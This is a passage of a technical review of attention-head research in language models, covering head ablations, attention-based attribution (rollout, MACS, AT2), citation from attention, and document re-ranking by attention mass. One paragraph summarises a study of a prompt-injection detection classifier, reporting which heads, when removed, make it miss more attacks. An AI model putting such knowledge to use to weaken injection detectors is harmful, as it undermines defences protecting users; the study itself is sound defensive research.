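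| Model | Heads disabled | Ranked by logit contribution | Ranked by attention mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50 | 0.077 | 0.346 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 20 | 0.369 | 0.118 |

In Qwen3-8B, attention mass was a much better guide for choosing heads than the retrieval score. Logit contribution did better than attention mass in three of the six models tested and about equally well in two. In Gemma-3-27B, attention mass did better once at least 20 heads were disabled. The logit contribution score covers only a head's direct path to the logits. Correcting for some of the later processing closed much of the gap in Gemma at 50 heads but made the score worse at choosing the very top heads.

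Choosing heads that raise the answer's logit and then finding that the answer disappears without them risks circularity. To check for this, Gema and colleagues disabled the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as contributing to the answer mainly from outside the passage. Performance was close to that with random heads disabled. The check is less decisive than it seems, because a head that lowers the answer's logit when it attends to the passage also gets a negative score, and disabling such a head shouldn't hurt performance.

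Other tasks provide better evidence. Disabling the top heads left arithmetic and recall of well-known facts almost unchanged, but in Qwen3-8B it reduced accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. In both Gemma models and in OLMo-3.1-32B, however, disabling the heads with high retrieval scores reduced MuSiQue accuracy more than disabling the top heads did.

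The method identifies an important group of heads but doesn't show that each head matters. When Gema and colleagues patched heads one at a time, only two of the ten most effective heads in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B, were among the top ten by logit contribution.

### Working and idle heads that attend to the same symbol

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* describes heads that attend to the same place but differ greatly in effect. The paper tested 17 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on continuing sequences such as AAABAAA, where the next symbol is B. Some heads, which the paper calls novelty heads, attend mostly to the symbol that appears only once. In five of the eight patterns, that symbol is also the correct answer.

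Function-vector heads, which the paper selects by their estimated effect on the answer under patching, attended to the same symbol in the same five patterns. Removing the top 12.5% of heads ranked by this effect lowered accuracy by 42.6 percentage points more than removing random heads. Removing novelty heads lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points more than removing random heads, and usually lowered it less. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 800 novelty heads lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads lowered it to below 50%.

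The function-vector heads were bound to look important because they were selected for their effect. The novelty heads mattered surprisingly little, given that they attended to the answer. There was also little sign that they were important for something else, since removing them was again less harmful than removing random heads on seven of eight other tasks and about equally harmful on the eighth. The paper notes that other heads may do the same work as the novelty heads, and that comparing them with random heads from the same layers would help separate a head's role from its location.

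Combining several measures of a head's output can help, but not consistently. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) studied a classifier that detects prompt injection, meaning text that tries to make an AI system disobey its instructions. Their influence score for a head is the product of three quantities: the head's projection on the classifier's decision, the head's share of its layer's output, and the layer's share of all attention output. They removed the top six heads under this score and under two of those quantities, and tested the classifier on 30,000 prompts, a third of them attacks.

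The combined score worked best for choosing heads that seemed to help detect attacks. Removing the six heads it selected made the classifier miss 257 more attacks, compared with 161 for the projection alone and 117 for the share of output alone. For heads that seemed to help classify harmless prompts correctly, removing those selected by the projection alone caused the largest drop in F1 (0.015, compared with 0.009 for the combined score).

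But removing heads in this second group did not have the effect their selection implied. Without the six chosen by projection, the classifier got 47 more harmless prompts right and missed 273 more attacks. Without those chosen by the combined score, it got only nine fewer harmless prompts right, out of about 20,000. Bouger and colleagues attribute the small effects to other parts of the network compensating for the missing heads.

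### When the removal test is wrong

A removal test can fail because the code doesn't remove the head. The output matrix of an attention block combines the results of all its heads, so the code has to zero a head's result before this step. Suppose two heads produce the numbers 2 and 3, and the output matrix turns them into their sum and difference, 5 and −1. Removing the first head should give 3 and −3. Zeroing the first number after the output matrix instead gives 0 and −1, which isn't the result of removing either head.

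*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* found this error in existing code and measured its consequences in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. On a task of copying repeated words, the effects measured with the incorrect method had a correlation of 0.057 with those measured with the correct one, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001.

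The choice of outcome measure can also hide an effect. GPT-2 small answered none of the paper's arithmetic questions correctly, so no removal could lower its accuracy. It was 99.5% accurate on the copying task, where a removal could greatly reduce its confidence without changing its answers. Log-probability avoids both problems because it can change even when accuracy doesn't. Its average was −7.44 on arithmetic and −0.83 on copying.

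Bayram had the same difficulty with OLMo-2, which found the passphrase every time. Disabling part of any one of the top 30 retrieval heads didn't change this, but disabling the low-frequency components in all 30 at once lowered recall to 0.885. The single-head results therefore show only that the model could spare any one of these heads on an easy task, not that the heads are unimportant.

Removing control heads shows how much damage to expect from removing heads in general. The study of GPT-2 chose five heads on one set of copying examples and tested them on another, where removing one of them lowered the log-probability by an average of 0.412. The average was 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five heads and 0.051 for 1,000 sets matched by layer. Matching by layer is useful because four of the five chosen heads were in the first two layers, where a disturbance can affect all later layers.

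Removing the chosen heads had a larger effect than removing any of the control sets. This does not show that the heads specialise in copying, because removing them also lowered the log-probability of correct arithmetic answers. The evidence that they matter for copying in particular was already weak, and it weakened further in a preplanned second run with 500 examples (p = 0.274).

The study of GPT-2 replaced each head's output with zeros and did not test whether average outputs would give the same results.

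Backup heads can also distort the result by compensating for the heads removed. Lin and colleagues masked increasing numbers of the heads active at each step in Llama-3.1-8B and looked for heads that began to copy only after the masking. When they masked five or more, an average of 4.5 to 7 heads from the fixed top 20 took over. This was not enough to preserve the answers, and accuracy fell to zero with 20 heads masked.

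Removing only part of a group of heads can therefore make it seem that the group has no role. In Qwen2.5-14B, Bayram found that disabling the low-frequency components in 30% of the retrieval heads reduced recall by 0.045, while disabling them in half of the heads reduced it by 0.585 and in all of them by 0.975.

Removing a whole group makes compensation less likely, but it can't show which members matter. Removing a list of 50 heads has the same effect whether all 50 contribute to it or only ten do. Removing the heads in stages gives a rough idea of how much each part of the list contributes. In the NoLiMa test of Qwen3-8B, removing the first five heads lowered the score by 0.080 and removing the other 45 lowered it by another 0.321, so the first five accounted for about twice as much per head as the rest.

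## Weighting heads by how well their attention predicts removal effects

Removing heads shows which ones a model needs, but someone checking an answer usually wants to know which passages influenced it. Attention could show this with little compute if its errors were regular enough that a correction fitted once also worked on new text. Researchers have tried combining the attention of many heads in simple ways and by fitting the combination to the measured effects of removing text.

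### Combining heads without calibration

The simplest combination is average attention, the mean attention mass on a passage across all heads and layers. It treats a head that retrieves the answer the same as one that attends to punctuation. In earlier work that Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe, average attention came close to removal-based methods for some language models and was very inaccurate for others. A user can't tell from the attention weights alone which kind of model they have.

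Average attention also misses indirect routes through the states of other tokens. Attention rollout tries to include these routes by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers:

rollout = A⁽ᴸ⁾ A⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ ⋯ A⁽¹⁾

Each matrix holds one layer's attention weights, usually averaged over heads, and many versions adjust it for the residual stream. In the product of these matrices, the entry for the last position and a given token is the sum of the products of weights along every path between them.

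Suppose that in each layer the last token gives 0.5 of its attention to the start marker, 0.3 to "2018" and 0.2 to itself, while "2018" divides its attention equally between the start marker and itself. Rollout gives the start marker a weight of 0.50 after one layer, 0.75 after two and 0.88 after three, while the weight on "2018" falls from 0.30 to 0.21 and then 0.12. The start marker can attend only to itself, so any weight that reaches it stays there. Multiplying attention across many layers therefore tends to concentrate weight on a token that carries almost no information.

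In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested rollout on Llama 3.1-8B with 350 questions from SQuAD, a dataset whose answers appear in the supplied text. They measured how highly each method ranked the answer's tokens, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Rollout scored 0.147, barely above the 0.113 for random scores. They suggest that rollout did poorly because it adds up many weak paths, and because attention spreads out and token states become more alike in deep models with long texts.

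Their own method, MACS, ignores indirect paths and rewards tokens that receive strong attention in layer after layer. Apart from a small adjustment that hardly affected the results, the score of token j is

score(j) = Πₗ [0.8 × maxₕ A(t, j) + 0.2]

where the maximum is over the heads of layer l. The 0.2 stops one layer with no attention from erasing the score. MACS scored 0.601, and replacing the maximum with the average over heads lowered this only to 0.570. Averaging heads therefore can't have been rollout's main problem.

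These figures measure how well a method finds the answer, and they are taken at the best moment during generation, which a user without the answer couldn't identify. Lan and colleagues also masked tokens in order of importance, once starting with the most important and once with the least, and compared how much of the original answer survived. This test comes closer to measuring influence. MACS scored 0.315 on it and rollout 0.082, while AttnLRP, a slower method that works backwards from the output, scored 0.323.

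MACS can give a low score to a passage that matters in only one layer. By its formula, a token with a weight of 0.1 in all 32 layers scores about 10,000 times as high as one with 0.9 in a single layer and zero in the rest. An attention sink should score very highly, but the test covered only the tokens of the supplied text, so it excluded the start marker.

### Comparing predicted and actual effects

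Cohen-Wang and colleagues use "sources" to mean the pieces of input that a method scores, which can be tokens, sentences or whole passages. They evaluate the scores with two measures.

The **top-k drop** is the fall in the answer's log-probability when the k highest-scoring sources are gone:

top-k drop = log p(answer | full input) − log p(answer | input without the top k)

A larger drop means the method found more important sources. The **linear datamodeling score** (LDS) also tests the other sources. The researcher removes many random sets of sources and records the answer's probability each time. The method's prediction each time is the sum of the remaining sources' scores. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the recorded probabilities.

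In this invented example, a model is given three sources and answers that the library reopened in 2018. Source A is a notice that states the date, B is a newspaper article that lets a reader work it out, and C is a page of opening hours. Head 1 has attention masses of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 on A, B and C, and head 2 has 0.10, 0.05 and 0.75. Averaging the two heads gives scores of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.40. Doubling head 1's masses and ignoring head 2 gives 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10.

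| Sources kept | Log-probability of "2018" | Prediction from average attention | Prediction from weighted heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | −0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| A, B | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| A, C | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| A | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B, C | −1.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B | −1.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| C | −3.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| None | −4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Average attention ranks C first, but removing C lowers the log-probability by only 0.1. The weighted heads rank A first, and removing A lowers it by 1.4. Their LDS is 1 because their predictions put all eight cases in the right order.

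Average attention has an LDS of 0.67 even though it ranks the useless source first. None of its scores is negative, so its prediction rises whenever the model keeps more sources, and the actual probability usually rises too. This is probably why even random scores had an average LDS of about 0.30 in all four models tested in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*. An LDS should be compared with that baseline rather than zero.

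A perfect LDS also doesn't mean the predicted effects have the right size. In the example, removing A causes a drop of 1.4 and removing B causes a drop of 0.3, but removing both causes a drop of 3.7, more than twice the sum of the two separate drops.

### One coefficient per head

Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed Attribution with Attention (AT2), which learns how much to rely on each head. The score of a source S is

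score(S) = Σₕ θₕ massₕ(S)

where θₕ is the coefficient of head h and massₕ(S) is the attention mass from the answer's tokens to S. For Llama-3.1-8B, this means 1,024 coefficients. They fitted them as follows:

1. Collect 2,000 prompts and the model's answers to them.
2. For each prompt, remove a random selection of tokens 32 times, with each token having a 50% chance of removal, and record the probability of a sentence from the answer.
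3. Start with the same coefficient for every head, which is average attention.
4. Adjust the coefficients to raise the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual effects.
5. Keep the final coefficients and use them on new text.

To remove a token, they blocked attention to it in every head and layer. They also converted each probability p to log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value, as a sum of scores can. Because correlation doesn't depend on scale, AT2 scores rank the sources but don't give the expected fall in log-probability.

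Fitting AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model. Scoring a new text then takes less than half the time of one run, even if AT2 has to recompute the attention weights because the software didn't store them. The main alternative, fitting a separate linear model to each new text with one coefficient per source, needs at least 32 runs per text for similar accuracy. AT2 therefore takes less computation in total after about 2,000 texts.

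### Results on text and images

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on three models. For Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, they traced answers and summaries to the supplied text in four datasets. For DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, they traced the final response mainly to that reasoning. They compared AT2 with average attention, gradients of the answer's log-probability, and linear models fitted to each text using 32 to 256 removals.

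AT2 consistently beat average attention and gradients, and did about as well as models fitted to each text using a substantial number of removals. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly, so that model's attention weights did contain information about influence that averaging had hidden. In the example about field goals, average attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token, while AT2 picked out text related to the answer.

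Coefficients fitted on a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those fitted on the task being tested, and coefficients fitted with single tokens as sources also worked when the sources were sentences.

The researchers also used AT2 to choose which passages to keep for HotpotQA questions. Models answered better with only the selected passages than with all of them, and AT2's selections helped more than those made using average attention or a linear model fitted with 32 removals. Because this test measured whether the answers were correct, it doesn't measure how much the passages influenced them.

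*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* applies the same approach to regions of an image. It fits the coefficients on 2,000 examples, which takes about 4.5 hours on one graphics processor. These are its average results on five kinds of task for two models that reason about images:

| Method | LDS, Qwen3-VL-8B | Top-5 drop, Qwen3-VL-8B | LDS, GLM-4.1V-9B | Top-5 drop, GLM-4.1V-9B |
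|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Gradients of the input | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Token activation maps | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Fitted coefficients | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.98 |

Average attention performs much closer to random scores than to the fitted coefficients. The fitted coefficients are only slightly better than the best slower methods, so their main advantage is speed. For Qwen3-VL-8B, they take 0.024 seconds per ten tokens, compared with 1.90 for token activation maps and 2.60 for AttnLRP. Deeper neural networks are no more accurate than the simple weighted sum.

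The coefficients were fitted only on cases where the model's final answer was correct, so they may suit successful reasoning better than mistakes, which someone debugging a model most wants to explain.

### What the coefficients do not show

A high coefficient in AT2 means that a head attends to text whose removal changes the answer, but the head itself may contribute nothing. Because the removals block attention to the text in every head at once, a head that contributes nothing can get the same coefficient as one that does contribute, if both attend to the same places. The novelty heads that attend to the right symbol but can be removed with little harm show that such heads exist. If two heads have identical attention, coefficients of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 all give the same predictions.

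Measuring what heads contribute requires removing heads instead of text. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a method that removes a random 75% of a model's heads 10,000 times for each example, then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which heads were intact. The linear model's coefficients estimate the effects of the heads themselves, but the method needs about 300 times as many runs per example as fitting AT2 does.

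A fixed coefficient also can't account for differences between value vectors. It can reflect that one head usually has more effect than another, but not that the same head raises the answer's logit when it attends to "2018" and lowers it when it attends to "1921". Cohen-Wang and colleagues raise a related problem. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both. If it then answers "cat", AT2 may credit the evidence for "dog" with producing that answer.

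Redundant sources are a harder problem, because AT2 adds up the effects of separate sources. With the two copies of the library notice, removing one lowers the log-probability by about 0.01 if the other remains and by 3.68 if the other is missing. In random removals, the other copy is missing half the time, so a linear model fitted to the log-probabilities would give each copy the average of these effects, about 1.8. This correctly predicts the effect of removing both copies but greatly overstates the effect of removing one. Linear models fitted to each text make the same error, so AT2's agreement with them is not evidence that it handles redundancy.

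The results may also not extend to larger models or much longer prompts. The three text models have at most 8 billion parameters, and a new model needs its own coefficients. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted the general coefficients for supplied text on prompts of up to 10,000 characters, and their Natural Questions test used articles of up to 20,000 characters. Competing text dilutes attention mass more in some heads than in others, so coefficients fitted on short prompts might weight the heads badly in prompts of several hundred thousand tokens.

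### Attention and influence across 16 models

Average attention follows influence to some extent, at least over whole documents. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) compares two measures for every token in a text. A token's marginal attention is the attention it receives from all positions, multiplied by the length of its transformed value vector and summed over heads. Its marginal influence is how strongly the logits at its own and later positions respond to small changes in its input vector. Because marginal influence is a gradient measure, it may not match the effect of removing the token.

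In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the Spearman correlation between the two figures, adjusted for position, averaged 0.635 over 85 documents. It fell to 0.534 without the value vectors. Maiorca and colleagues explain the agreement with a simplified model of one attention layer. If the attention weights stay fixed, the output's response to a token through one head is proportional to the attention weight. Adding up the heads then works as long as their contributions don't cancel. In the four trained models they checked, cancellation reduced the total by at most 17%.

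The study's higher correlations come from a comparison of 16 models and measure how well the models agree with each other, not how well attention predicts influence. Each model's marginal attention had a correlation of 0.861 with the average of the others. For marginal influence, estimated with a gradient method that takes less compute, the correlation was 0.772. The correlation between attention and influence comes from one small model.

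The researchers also measured influence in four Mamba models, which have no attention mechanism. Influence in these models correlated with the attention profile that transformers share (0.42 to 0.47) nearly as strongly as influence in Qwen2.5-0.5B did (0.50). Much of the agreement therefore seems to come from the text. Some words matter to any model that predicts text well, and transformers tend to attend to them, so a correlation with average attention is weak evidence about how a particular model used a passage.

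### Citations from selected layers and heads

Systems that attach citations to answers usually use attention from one layer or a few heads. *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) averages the heads of one layer near the middle of the model. For each answer token, it keeps the two prompt tokens with the most attention, then discards isolated ones, which are often attention sinks. It cites the passage with the highest total.

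They tested citations against human labels and, separately, by removing the cited passage and measuring the fall in the log-probability of the cited words. These are the results for Qwen2-7B on QuoteSum, a set of questions with several passages each:

| Method | Citations that match human labels | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Random passage | – | 0.81 |
| Attention | 79.4% | 4.08 |
| Similarity of internal states | 80.4% | 5.85 |
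| Attention, with related words | 93.3% | 6.17 |
| Most influential passage | – | 6.41 |

Attention alone matched the human labels about as often as the similarity of internal states did, but it was clearly worse at finding influential passages. The improved version uses grammatical analysis to add the attention of other words in the same statement. For "one" in "The company earned one million dollars", it also includes the attention of "company" and "earned". Changing the positions from which attention was read made a large difference, even with the same heads.

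Ding and colleagues also used Llama 2's attention to find citations for answers that Qwen2 had written. Removing the cited passages lowered Qwen2's log-probability for its answers by 6.18, practically the same as when the citations came from its own attention. The method can therefore find influential passages without information from inside the model that wrote the answer. It probably finds text that matches the answer closely enough to matter to either model. Such text is easier to find on benchmarks like theirs, where answers mostly quote the passages word for word.

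*Reading Citations from Attention*, an anonymous submission from 2026, uses a single head to cite sources. To choose the head, the method matches each answer sentence to source sentences by meaning. A head scores higher if its most attended token lies in the matching source sentence, and lower if it focuses on one source when nothing matches. To cite a source, the method adds up the chosen head's attention over each source sentence, and it omits the citation if the attention is too spread out.

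Citations from this head had F1 scores of 82.7 to 86.4 out of 100 across four models. LongCite-8B, a model trained to write citations, scored 72.0 with the citations it wrote and 86.4 with those from its attention. For Qwen2.5-7B, averaging the top ten heads instead of using the best one lowered F1 from 82.7 to 81.2, so the choice among the top heads mattered little. These results are preliminary, and the paper's limitations section describes an unrelated study about merging models.

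The study used GPT-4o to check whether the cited text supported each statement, but did not run a removal test. The scores therefore measure support, which can differ from influence when the model can produce the answer without the cited text.

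## Document ranking and cache trimming by attention mass

Search systems use attention mass to rank documents, and the software that runs language models uses it to decide which parts of a long prompt to keep in memory. Both uses have measurable outcomes, so they provide large-scale tests of what attention mass can predict.

### Ranking documents by attention from the query

Many search systems work in two stages. A fast method picks perhaps 100 documents, then a slower model, the re-ranker, puts them in a better order. A language model can re-rank by writing out a ranking, as in RankGPT, but writing takes time, and weaker models often produce rankings that software can't read.

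Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2024), in *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers*, rank documents by attention instead, so the model doesn't have to write anything. Their method, in-context re-ranking (ICR), puts all the candidates into one prompt, followed by the query. It then adds up the attention mass each document receives from the query's tokens over all heads and layers.

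The raw totals are biased. Whatever the query was, the models gave more attention to documents at the beginning and end of the prompt, and to titles, names and punctuation. ICR therefore runs the model a second time with "N/A" as the query and subtracts the result:

score(d) = mass(d, from the query) − mass(d, from "N/A")

ICR does this subtraction token by token and drops tokens whose difference is unusually far below their document's average. The second run reuses the documents' stored states, so it adds only about 30% to the computation.

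These invented figures are for the question of when the town library reopened:

| Document | Mass from the question | Mass from "N/A" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of opening hours, first in the prompt | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Notice about the reopening | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Page about the swimming pool | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The list of opening hours has the highest mass, but it would have almost as much without a question. After the subtraction, the notice ranks first.

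Chen and colleagues argue that ICR doesn't favour long documents, because each token's attention weights sum to 1. That doesn't follow, since a long document can still take a larger share of the total. The subtraction probably does more to correct for length, because a longer document tends to have more of both masses.

The tests of ICR used web searches and datasets from BEIR, a collection of search benchmarks. The models re-ordered the top 100 documents from BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. The measure was nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant documents are near the top of the first ten.

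With Llama-3.1-8B, ICR averaged 49.1 across datasets, RankGPT 48.6 and BM25 40.1. The paper's headline figure for ICR's lead over RankGPT is much larger, 8.4 points, because it is an average over queries, which gives more weight to datasets with more queries. With Mistral-7B, which produced a usable ranking for RankGPT only 34.3% of the time, ICR led RankGPT by 6.5 points even when every dataset counted equally.

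Both the subtraction and the choice of reading positions mattered. On two of the datasets, leaving out the subtraction lowered Llama's average from 57.1 to 50.0. Reading attention only from the last token of the query lowered it to 46.3.

ICR did especially well on FEVER, where a document is relevant if it supports or refutes a claim. One claim was that Krzysztof Kieślowski directed *Night of the Living Dead*. ICR ranked the passage naming the real director, George A. Romero, first, while BM25 had ranked it 11th and RankGPT 28th. Attention can therefore reflect more than shared words, although these can still cause ranking errors. On DBPedia-Entity, where many irrelevant documents repeat words from the query, Llama scored 35.3 with ICR and 41.4 with RankGPT.

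### Selecting heads on labelled examples

ICR counts every head equally. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) first measure how much attention each head gives to documents people have labelled as relevant. They keep the 16 heads with the highest average mass, or 32 in a 70-billion-parameter model, and call them QRHeads. The selection requires about 100 labelled questions but not their answers. Three separate samples of 128 questions produced lists of 64 heads with at least 50 in common, and their ranking scores differed by no more than 0.3 points.

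The table compares QRHeads with other choices. The search scores are nDCG@10 on BEIR with the documents in random order. Recall is the percentage of relevant passages that each choice retrieved from long chat histories.

| Heads used | Search, Llama-3.1-8B | Recall, Llama-3.1-8B | Search, Qwen2.5-7B | Recall, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 random heads | 37.5 | 59.8 | 19.9 | 57.2 |
| All heads | 42.8 | 73.2 | 22.6 | 67.1 |
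| 16 heads that copy text | 43.4 | 81.5 | 27.4 | 70.7 |
| 16 QRHeads | 47.5 | 85.6 | 31.9 | 83.2 |

Retrieval heads are identified by their literal copying of text. QRHeads outperform them mostly because selecting QRHeads doesn't require copying. When Zhang, Yin and colleagues chose QRHeads on the same artificial test used to identify retrieval heads, Llama still scored 46.8.

Selecting heads helped much less when the documents were in BM25's order, as they usually are. Llama then scored 48.5 with all heads and 49.7 with QRHeads, and Qwen scored 42.8 and 44.2. BM25 alone scored 38.4, which is higher than Qwen's score on shuffled documents, even with QRHeads. Much of Qwen's success in the usual test must therefore have come from the order of the documents in its prompt, an effect the subtraction had not removed.

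A head can also have a high mass on the relevant document and nearly as much on a misleading one. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, therefore compare the two. They use 1,000 questions, each with one relevant document and 49 that look relevant but aren't. The score of a head is

exp(s⁺/t) / [exp(s⁺/t) + Σ exp(s⁻/t)]

where s⁺ is its mass on the relevant document, the sum runs over its masses s⁻ on the others, and t controls how much small differences count.

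Suppose one head gives the relevant document an attention mass of 0.30 and the only competing document 0.28, while another head gives them 0.20 and 0.02. The first head ranks higher by mass alone. With t = 0.1, the contrastive scores are 0.55 and 0.86, so the second head ranks higher. Tran and colleagues keep the top eight heads by this score, less than 1% of the total, and call them CoRe heads.

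They re-ordered the top 40 documents from an embedding-based search, whose own order scored 49.1 on average over 15 BEIR datasets:

| Model | All heads | QRHeads | CoRe heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 47.9 | 48.9 | 50.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.2 | 51.3 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 49.2 | 48.6 | 52.4 |
| Granite-3.2-8B | 49.1 | 50.0 | 51.0 |

Ranking with CoRe heads scored 1.9 to 3.2 points higher than ranking with all heads. With a good first-stage search, using all heads barely improved the order and, in Mistral, made it worse. On Quora, where the task is to find duplicates of a question, every attention-based ranking was worse than the original order. The original order scored 86.7, while Llama scored 78.7 with all heads, 74.6 with QRHeads and 82.3 with CoRe heads.

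### Training the model to rank by attention

In *HeadRank*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed that documents in the middle of a long list tend to receive almost identical attention, which makes them hard to rank. They selected heads by CoRe score, which they reduced for heads whose attention is widely spread. They then trained the model, using 211 queries and pairs of documents with adjacent relevance grades, to give the more relevant document more attention and to separate the scores of the middle documents.

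On 11 benchmarks with Qwen3-4B, the average nDCG@10 was 40.1 for all heads, 44.3 for CoRe heads, 44.7 for QRHeads and 46.7 for HeadRank. Only the first three figures compare ways of choosing heads in an unchanged model. QRHeads scored slightly higher than CoRe heads here but 3.8 points lower with a similar Qwen model in the CoRe study, so neither way of choosing heads is reliably better.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues selected QRHeads by attention and removed them only afterwards, as a test. Wang and colleagues wrongly describe these heads as identified through causal interventions.

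RE³RANK ranks documents by the attention they receive from written reasoning instead of from the question. One model (the generator) writes the reasoning, and another (the scorer) measures the attention. The reasoning can include people or facts that link the question to the relevant document but don't appear in the question. To choose attention heads, Yan and colleagues had a model write reasoning for 800 labelled questions, then kept the two heads with the highest attention from the reasoning to the relevant documents.

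They then trained the generator and the scorer together on 38,000 questions. Choosing a token is a discrete step, which would normally stop the ranking error from reaching the generator, so during training they treated each chosen token as a weighted mixture of all possible tokens. This gave an approximate signal for improving the reasoning.

The 4-billion-parameter version averaged 82.23 across nine benchmarks. QRRanker, which is the same size and uses attention from the question, averaged 79.12, and the original search order averaged 70.27. The 3.11-point gain over QRRanker can't be attributed to the reasoning alone, because the training also differed.

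### Predicting relevance without measuring use

These results show that attention can predict which documents people consider relevant, but they are not evidence that the model used those documents. A relevance label stays the same whatever the model answers, and most of these rankers don't produce an answer.

Subtracting the "N/A" scores may even make attention mass a worse measure of influence. If a model always attends heavily to the first document in a prompt, that attention distorts the ranking, but it may still affect what the model writes, so a measure of influence would have to include it.

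Tran and colleagues found that CoRe heads are concentrated in the middle layers, so they deleted the last half of each model's layers. The rankings stayed nearly as accurate, while memory use fell by up to 40% and time by up to 20%. The ranking therefore cannot reflect anything the later layers would do in producing an answer.

A small model can find the right passages without being able to use them. Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested this on CLIPPER, a set of claims to check against whole books. When QRHeads from the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 ranked the chapters, the top five included 94.6% of the relevant ones, but the model scored only 24.4% when it checked the claims against those chapters. The 70-billion-parameter Llama found 98.2% and scored 74.1%. The difference in retrieval is far too small to explain the difference in accuracy.

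With Llama 3.1-8B, ICR improved on the search engine's order when judged by relevance labels, whereas in the study by Zhang, Bi and colleagues, ranking by attention made the order worse when judged by usefulness. The studies also used different data and different ways of reading attention, so the choice between measuring relevance and usefulness may not explain the whole difference in results.

When Zhang, Yin and colleagues disabled the top 32 QRHeads in Llama-3.1-8B, the model almost completely failed to find a sentence planted in a long text. Disabling the top 32 copying heads did much less damage, and only eight heads were in both groups. QRHeads therefore matter for retrieval, but this test removes heads rather than documents, so it can't confirm that the attention mass on a document measures that document's influence.

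In *Attention Weights as an Indicator*, Jin, Song and colleagues (2026) examined how document quality, document position, token type and the way of combining weights affect attention in RAG. They used their findings to rank, place and filter documents, which outperformed other methods without any training. The improvement supports using attention to choose and arrange documents, but a document that helps when moved to a better position may still have had little influence in its original one.

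A ranking always puts some document first, even if none is relevant. *AttnComp* (2025) suggests that attention can also help decide whether to filter at all. Its prompts contained either the top 20 search results, results from further down the list, or random Wikipedia passages. As the documents became less relevant, 16 heads in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B gave more attention to the first token, a common attention sink. High attention mass on the sink could therefore indicate that the search found nothing useful.

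### Measuring use by removal

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Laws of Context Allocation*, measure use directly. They take an answer y of n tokens, remove one document d and compute

use(d) = (1/n) [log p(y, given all documents) − log p(y, given all except d)]

This is the removal effect per token. The answer is already written, so measuring each removal takes a single run of the model, without generating new text.

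The test of the measure used prompts with exactly two documents that supported different correct answers, plus other documents to fill the remaining places. In 24-document prompts where the other documents were about unrelated topics, BM25 and embedding similarity separated the two answer-bearing documents from the rest with AUROCs close to 1, while the removal measure reached 0.829.

The order reversed when the other documents were on the same topic but didn't contain the answer. In prompts with three documents, BM25 had an AUROC of 0.444 and embedding similarity 0.484, both slightly worse than guessing. The removal measure scored 0.876, and 0.824 with 24 documents. Relevance had looked like a good measure of use when the other documents were unrelated, because topic alone was enough to find the answer.

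These AUROCs don't apply directly to attention, which improves on BM25's order even among candidates that all resemble the query. But a test of whether attention measures use can mislead in the same way. If the unused documents are all off-topic, any measure that responds to the topic will do well.

Another limit of this test is that its labels record only which documents contain an answer. A model that answers from memory may use neither document. The removal measure would then be right to give both a low score, but the test would count this as a failure.

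Liu and colleagues also varied the number of documents, k. When they held the answer fixed, the share of documents that counted as used fell roughly in proportion to k^−0.68. Doubling the number of documents would therefore lower the share by about 38% but raise the number used by about 25%. They call this a dilution of attention, although they measured changes in the answer's probability, not attention weights.

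### Attention mass in very large collections

The re-rankers above choose among 20 to 200 documents. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* examined what happens when the collection grows from 500 to 10,000 documents, about a million tokens. Its model reads the collection and then writes the code number of the right document. The model is built on Qwen3-0.6B and was trained with 256 documents at a time.

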